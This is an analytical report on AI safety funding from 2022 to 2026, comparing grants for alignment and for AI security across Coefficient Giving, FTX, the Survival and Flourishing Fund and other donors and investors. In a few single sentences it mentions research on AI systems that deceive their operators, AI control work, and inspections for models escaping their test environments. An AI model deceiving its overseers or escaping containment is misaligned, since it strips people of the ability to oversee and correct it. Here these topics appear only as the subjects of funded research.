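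Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* (2024) records $2,937,000 for a team led by the computer scientist Percy Liang to measure how well AI agents can hack. The funder also supported Liang in creating Cybench, a benchmark that developers and government institutes use to test models before release. Coefficient Giving classifies Cybench and other hacking tests under "visibility" rather than safeguards.

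| What counts as AI security | Grants added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Work with security as its stated purpose | Pattern Labs, training and services | $7.5m |
| Tools that protect weights during evaluations | OpenMined | $18.5m |
| Research on AI's hacking ability | Stanford | $21.4m |
| All six gifts to RAND | RAND | $53.4m |

The table covers only a few known grants, so it does not estimate the funder's total spending on security. Adding OpenMined's grant alone more than doubles the narrowest total, and the broadest total is seven times the narrowest. A strict definition would exclude the Stanford grant and most of the RAND money. OpenMined's grant is the hardest to classify because its tools protect model weights, but the funder was paying for better evaluations.

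Relabeling a grant can also make security funding appear to displace technical safety funding. The Stanford grant came from the funder's request for proposals on benchmarks, so it is presumably part of the $46 million for technical safety in 2024. Counting it as security instead would lower the technical safety total to about $43 million and raise the security total by about $3 million, although no researcher's funding would have changed.

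### The large grants of 2026

In March 2026, Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not "increase dramatically" that year, because it wanted to put staff time into creating new organizations that could use more money later. By September, it was on track to commit more than $1 billion to technical safety, security and field-building, nearly three times the 2025 total. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its AI risk program had given a little over $450 million in roughly its first ten years.

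Coefficient Giving said it was moving quickly mainly because many experts had come to expect AI to transform society within a few years, and because other donors seemed likely to bring a lot of new money. It wanted organizations to grow early enough to use that money well. It also encouraged them to spend more on computing power and on competitive salaries for top researchers.

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for alignment research at Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base grant, and the other $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring and its need for computing power. Resolution plans to use AI to speed up theoretical research on alignment, alongside experiments, and to pass a small part of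 the money on to other researchers. The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation.

The full grant is five times the combined value of the six gifts to RAND. Its base amount alone is more than two-thirds of what Coefficient Giving gave to technical safety in 2025.

| Recipient | Amount | Period | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160m, of which $52m is conditional | Not stated | Alignment |
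| Redwood Research | More than $70m | 2 years | AI control and related safety research |
| Epoch AI | $68m | 3 years | Tracking AI progress |
| Jacob Tsimerman's institute | $10m | Initial grant | Bringing mathematicians into AI safety |

Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. Coefficient Giving approved the institute's grant 12 days after their first conversation. The four grants total at least $308 million if Resolution receives its conditional money, but the recipients won't get it all in 2026. The grants to Redwood and Epoch total $138 million, or about $58 million a year if spread evenly over their terms.

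None of the four grants is mainly for protecting AI systems from theft or sabotage, although Redwood's research on control overlaps with security. But Coefficient Giving chose which grants to publicize and may prefer to keep some security grants quiet. The list is therefore good evidence that alignment received a great deal of money in 2026, but it only weakly suggests that security received little.

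Staff time was still the main limit. A staff member estimated in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. One or two new hires could direct as much as Coefficient Giving gave to technical safety in all of 2024. Yet the funder routinely hired fewer people than it planned. It had closed a request for proposals so that staff could find founders and start new projects. In September it launched *Project Tailwind* (2026), a public call for people to start ambitious AI safety initiatives.

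One commenter doubted that grantmaking had to take so much work, naming five organizations that could use an extra $10 million and pointing out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's temporary grantmakers moved millions after a month or two of investigation. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that an organization could do good work and still have a funding gap because it wanted money from other donors, its extra spending didn't meet the funder's standard, or its request was still in the queue.

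The reply also shows that security and alignment might now compete for staff time. The grantmaker expected new staff to spend much of their time developing strategies for particular areas, including information security, and then looking for founders. This takes far more time per dollar than answering applications, so a few security projects could leave many alignment proposals waiting. The funder sometimes hires security specialists from outside, which avoids most of that delay. But it needs experienced managers before it can take on many junior grantmakers, and both subjects draw on those managers' limited time.

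## Other funders, investors and field-wide counts

During Open Philanthropy's lean years, the field also lost another large donor, the FTX Future Fund. The fund opened in February 2022 and closed that November, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. Known security grants were still very small then, so if alignment researchers ran short of money in 2023, the fund's collapse is a more likely cause than any shift toward security.

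### What FTX gave and what its collapse cost

Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. A 2026 dataset on the field's history puts the figure at $18.7 million. The lower figure covers only grants listed by name, while McAleese's estimate is based on the fund's whole grants database. The cutoff date also affects the total, since the *Overview* gives only about $20 million for the months up to June.

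Recipients may have kept less than either figure. They had to return many donations made after August 11, three months before the bankruptcy filing. McAleese therefore stopped counting at the start of August, but warned that FTX might not have honored all the earlier grants. The 2026 dataset compares its $18.7 million with a pledge of about $160 million, which exaggerates the shortfall in AI safety because the fund also supported other causes.

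The known AI grants went mostly to technical work. Redwood Research received $6.6 million, the research company Ought $5 million for its AI research assistant Elicit, and a Cornell mathematician $1.5 million for alignment theory. Neither McAleese nor the dataset lists a grant for protecting AI systems.

If the fund had kept up the pace of McAleese's estimate, it would have given AI safety about $64 million a year, more than the $46 million Open Philanthropy gave in 2023. The lower count implies about $37 million a year. A new fund might well have slowed down, but even $37 million is several times what any donor is known to have spent on AI security in a year.

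Smaller grants also became harder to get. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many individual researchers, paid out $12.16 million in the 16 months to April 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *April 2023*) and $5.36 million in the next 11 months (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024, *May 2023 to March 2024*). The monthly average fell by more than a third, from about $760,000 to $490,000, and the share of all applications the fund accepted fell from 37% to 19%.

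The fund's managers partly explained this in *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023), where they describe temporarily putting the weakest 40% or so of otherwise acceptable grants on hold because future funding was uncertain. FTX's collapse probably contributed to that uncertainty, though the fund also depended heavily on Open Philanthropy.

The Long-Term Future Fund's totals don't show how much went to security. McAleese estimates that about $4.3 million of the $6.67 million the fund granted in 2023 was for AI safety, but doesn't break that amount down. Some grants are also private. In the earlier period, 52 recipients of a combined $1.41 million asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants. In the later period, 25 recipients of a combined $790,000 or so asked for anonymity.

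### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

Jaan Tallinn supplies most of the money that the Survival and Flourishing Fund directs. The fund evaluates applications, and its donors make the grants. In each round, evaluators estimate how much good another dollar would do at each applicant, and Tallinn decides how much weight to give each evaluator. A program uses these figures to simulate ways of dividing the money. The evaluators then discuss the results and revise their estimates, and Tallinn makes final adjustments. The system favors applicants that at least one evaluator is excited about, so a security project can get funding with strong support from just one evaluator.

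The rounds listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* add up to $18.1 million in 2022, $42.3 million in 2023 and $24.0 million in 2024. The 2023 figure includes $9.6 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate program that Tallinn also largely paid for. The total rose by about $24 million that year, roughly as much as FTX had given AI safety in half a year, so Tallinn replaced part of the lost FTX funding.

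In 2025 the total was $34.9 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). About $9.7 million of this was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if recipients raise money elsewhere. Some of the rest went to other causes, such as biosecurity and longevity. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorts the 89 recipients by cause and estimates that AI received about $29.4 million, or 86%, but it doesn't separate AI security from alignment.

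The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant lists include some security projects. Its list for the second half of 2023 has a $32,500 grant called "Jones Cybersecurity for AI" (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). A year later, the fund held a separate $4.1 million round for secure chip hardware, to which Tallinn gave $2.7 million, the Future of Life Institute $1 million and the investor Blake Borgeson $0.4 million.

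That round funded "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", devices that could prove how someone is using an AI chip and automatically enforce agreed limits. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) gives their purpose as verifying agreements about advanced AI, which is a governance aim. But the devices are useless if their owners can tamper with them, so much of the engineering is security work. The largest sums went to the engineering companies Earendil ($1.34 million for two projects) and Amodo Design ($1.23 million). TamperSec, which works on protecting chips from physical attack, received $461,000. Tallinn also gave Saturn Data $500,000 for prototypes of similar devices, according to Longterm Wiki.

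The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $19.9 million in grants from the fund's main round that year, none of them for protecting AI systems. Excluding the chip round, the fund therefore gave $22.4 million less in 2024 than in 2023. Tallinn's $2.7 million for chips would explain only about an eighth of that drop, even if all of it would otherwise have gone to other applicants.

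The fund's budget was also flexible. It gave $21 million in the first half of 2023 after estimating $10 million, and recommended $34.3 million in 2025 after estimating $10 million to $20 million. When a donor is willing to exceed the plan for good applications, a security grant doesn't have to take money from alignment grants.

Six recipients on the 2025 list match a search for "secure" or "security", and they received $4.6 million in total. Of this, $2.25 million went to SecureDNA and SecureBio, which work on biosecurity, and $1.02 million went to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, which worked on AI policy. The other three grants were for general support, with no mention of protecting AI systems. The $186,000 for Ulyssean, a company whose name doesn't mention security, is a better candidate for AI security funding, because its 2026 grant was for "AI verification and security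 tools".

By 2026 security was easier to find. The fund's main round grew to $63.6 million, with Dustin Moskovitz as a second major donor, and included four clear security grants:

- $1.17 million for Trustless TEE, a project on secure enclaves
- $598,000 for TamperSec, this time explicitly for protecting model weights as well as verification
- $439,000 for Security Level 5, most of it from Moskovitz
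- $338,000 for Ulyssean

Together the four grants come to about $2.5 million, or 4% of the round. The fund's sister company is also offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between AI companies. Before a model's release, the inspections would look for security risks such as leaks from the laboratory or the model escaping its test environment. Tallinn has promised at least $5 million, twice the value of the four grants. The prize would pay for checking security, but the companies would still have to fix any problems the inspectors found.

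### Donors with thin or private records

Longview Philanthropy directed more than $50 million to over 50 projects in 2025, including work on nuclear weapons. Only a small part of this is public. Its Emerging Challenges Fund, formerly the Longtermism Fund, raised $1.5 million that year and made six grants. The grants supported AI policy, dialogue on arms control, tests of AI capabilities, and research on biological misuse and social effects, but not the protection of AI systems.

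Longview reports on its private Frontier AI Fund only to donors, partly so that it can support confidential projects, which may well include security work. It says it helped start the field of hardware-enabled mechanisms, the same broad area as Tallinn's chip round, but gives no total for its spending there. Its public record is therefore weak evidence of whether it spends a lot or a little on security.

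Even less is known about the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, one of the backers of the British Alignment Project. It appears to publish neither yearly totals nor a full list of grants.

The Foresight Institute, which also supports the SL5 Task Force, offers $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year through its *Secure AI Grant* program. The program funds four subjects: security technologies, automated research and forecasting, "multi-agent security" and neurotechnology. Multi-agent security here mostly means getting AI agents and people to cooperate without harmful collusion. Foresight doesn't publish how it divides the money among the subjects, but if the shares were equal, security technologies would get $1.1 million to $1.4 million a year.

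Foresight's *Request for Proposals* for security technologies also extends beyond protecting AI models to community-owned computing centers, mathematical proofs that software is secure, and the use of AI to find weaknesses in power systems and other infrastructure. Its examples of past projects include a test of language models' hacking ability, a database of AI security incidents, and training for professionals who protect companies' AI services, none of which is mainly about keeping a leading model's weights from a foreign state.

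The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund started in late 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Tallinn and several foundations. It awarded about $4 million in 2024 and $5.2 million in 2025. Three of the 11 projects funded in 2025 concern cybersecurity. One compares people's performance in cyber operations with and without AI tools, one tests AI on industrial control systems, and one measures the risks of AI agents that can operate a computer. If their grants were average in size, the three together received about $1.4 million. A strict definition of AI security would exclude them because they study what AI can do to other systems.

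The company-backed fund paid for alignment research alongside its cybersecurity program. The same group of grants included research on AI systems that deceive their operators and on oversight of many AI agents working together. One recipient was FAR.AI, a technical safety nonprofit. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, funding committed in 2025 will let it grow from 15 researchers to more than 30.

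Founders Pledge showed a similar pattern. Its *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) lists five grants worth over $1 million for evaluating AI models and coordinating governance work. The charity cites the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model as a reason for urgency, but it responded by funding tests of whether models manipulate people, along with groups that support regulators. Alarm about cyberattacks can lead donors to fund evaluation and policy instead of AI security.

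### Two counts of the whole field

McAleese built the *Overview* from the largest donors' public grant databases. It groups funding by donor, including Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and FTX, and has no category for security or alignment. Tracking how the mix of subjects changed would require re-sorting the underlying grants by subject.

One reader argued in the comments that information security is a separate field from AI safety, although both reduce the risk from AI. A count based on that view would exclude security grants, so a shift of money from alignment to security would appear as a fall in total funding, while a count that included both would show no change.

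The main chart also omits small funds, universities and AI companies. McAleese estimated the companies' contribution separately by multiplying the size of their safety teams by typical salaries, then doubling the result to cover other costs. For Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, this gave about $32 million a year (range $19 million to $54 million).

These counts exclude companies' security staff. The *Overview* puts the full cost of an employee at OpenAI or Anthropic at about $600,000 a year. At that rate, the team of about 100 that RAND recommends for SL4 would cost one company $60 million a year, nearly twice McAleese's estimate for the safety staff of all four companies. Most spending on AI security may therefore not come from donors.

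The 2026 dataset is wider, covering 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, including $763.6 million in "itemized grants". Philanthropy accounts for $415 million of this, government for $339 million, and the AI Safety Fund for the remaining $9 million. Much of the government money consists of announced budgets, not payments. The largest item is the £100 million for Britain's original AI taskforce, which was only partly for safety.

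The dataset sorts funding by subject but has no category for security work such as protecting model weights, although the accompanying history mentions a cluster of new AI security companies. Its largest category is field-building, at $326 million, because it includes the British taskforce. The evaluations category totals $97 million, mostly the budgets of the Canadian, Australian and European AI institutes, and includes the AI Safety Fund's cybersecurity projects. Another $84 million has no specific subject.

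The dataset is also only loosely "itemized". It has only 79 grant entries, fewer than the 89 organizations the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported in 2025 alone. It records that fund's giving as yearly totals, which include money for biosecurity and longevity and do not list the $4.1 million chip round separately.

The dataset's gaps are large enough to reverse a finding. It shows $1.04 million in grants for interpretability, and the conclusion that research on the subject has far outpaced its funding is based on that total. But the *Overview* lists a single Open Philanthropy grant of $2.6 million for interpretability, made to EleutherAI in November 2023. If the dataset can miss most of the money for a well-known branch of alignment research, its subject totals can't show whether alignment lost funding to other subjects.

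### Venture capital

Private investment looks much more like a shift toward security. The 2026 dataset lists $268.5 million in venture capital for five companies, separately from grants.

| Company | Raised | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | $108.5m | Finding weaknesses in companies' AI models and software |
| HiddenLayer | $50m | Detecting attacks on AI models |
| Goodfire | $50m | Interpretability |
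| Gray Swan | $40m | Testing AI models and blocking attacks on them |
| Lakera | $20m | Filtering malicious inputs to AI applications |

Every company except Goodfire sells AI security, so security's share is $218.5 million, or 81%. The amounts aren't strictly comparable, because Protect AI raised its money over three rounds between 2022 and 2024, while Goodfire raised its $50 million in one. The dataset also leaves out Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which announced in September 2025 that it had raised $80 million from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Adding Irregular raises security's share to 86%.

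Security's share depends heavily on which companies count as safety companies. Conjecture, which the dataset also omits, had raised $25 million by the time of McAleese's count, and including it brings the share back down to 80%. Anthropic had raised over $7 billion by then, and counting it as a safety company, as some of its early supporters did, would reduce the share to about 4%.

Very little of this money could have gone to alignment grants. Venture investors buy part of a company hoping to sell it for more, and a nonprofit has no shares to sell. Palo Alto Networks, for example, bought Protect AI for $634.5 million, almost six times what the company had raised. Without AI security companies to invest in, these investors would most likely have backed other start-ups.

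Most of these firms also have different aims from the field's donors. A bank buys Lakera's product to stop customers from tricking its chatbot, which does little to prevent a foreign state from stealing the weights of the underlying model. Irregular is closer to the donors' concerns because it works with leading AI companies.

Venture-backed firms can still affect alignment research by hiring people who might otherwise have done it, but they can also reduce the need for donations. Open Philanthropy promised Pattern Labs $6.8 million in early 2024, and by 2025 investors had put in almost 12 times as much. If investors and customers can now fund the company, donors can direct future grants elsewhere.

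### The record from 2022 to 2025

The table below collects the grant figures, in millions of dollars and mostly by year of commitment. "Blank" means no usable figure is public, and a dash means the program made no grants that year.

| Kind of money | Source | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and other technical safety | Coefficient Giving | Blank | Blank | 46 | 157 |
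| | UK Alignment Project | – | – | – | 20 |
| Security | Coefficient Giving, dated grants | Blank | Blank | 7.0 | 0.2 |
| | Survival and Flourishing Fund, including secure chips | Blank | 0.03 | 4.6 | 0.2 |
| Unclassifiable | FTX Future Fund | 19–32 | – | – | – |
| | Survival and Flourishing Fund, other grants | 18.1 | 42.3 | 19.9 | 34.7 |
| | Coefficient Giving to RAND and three Washington institutes | 5.1 | 25.3 | 17.3 | 14.0 |
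| | Long-Term Future Fund | Blank | 6.7 | Blank | Blank |
| | Longview Philanthropy | Blank | Blank | Blank | Over 50 |
| | AI Safety Fund | – | – | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| | Foresight Institute | Blank | Blank | Blank | 4.5–5.5 |
| | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank |

Adding up the columns doesn't give a total for the field, because donors fund one another, some of the money went to other causes, and Coefficient Giving's technical total may include a few of its security grants. The table omits the later grant to CNAS and security grants without a clear date, such as the one to Wavefront Security. It also leaves out Open Philanthropy's older totals for 2022 and 2023, because they measure different things from the 2024 and 2025 figures.

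Known security grants fell from $11.6 million in 2024 to about $0.4 million in 2025, but the drop is misleading. The table counts all of Pattern Labs' two-year grant in 2024, along with Tallinn's chip round, which the fund didn't repeat in 2025. It counts no money for Coefficient Giving's support for the SL5 Task Force, which began in 2025, because the amount isn't public.

The unclassifiable rows make security's growth even harder to estimate because they total more than $100 million for 2025. If a tenth of that went to security, it would be over $10 million, more than 20 times the amount donors have identified.
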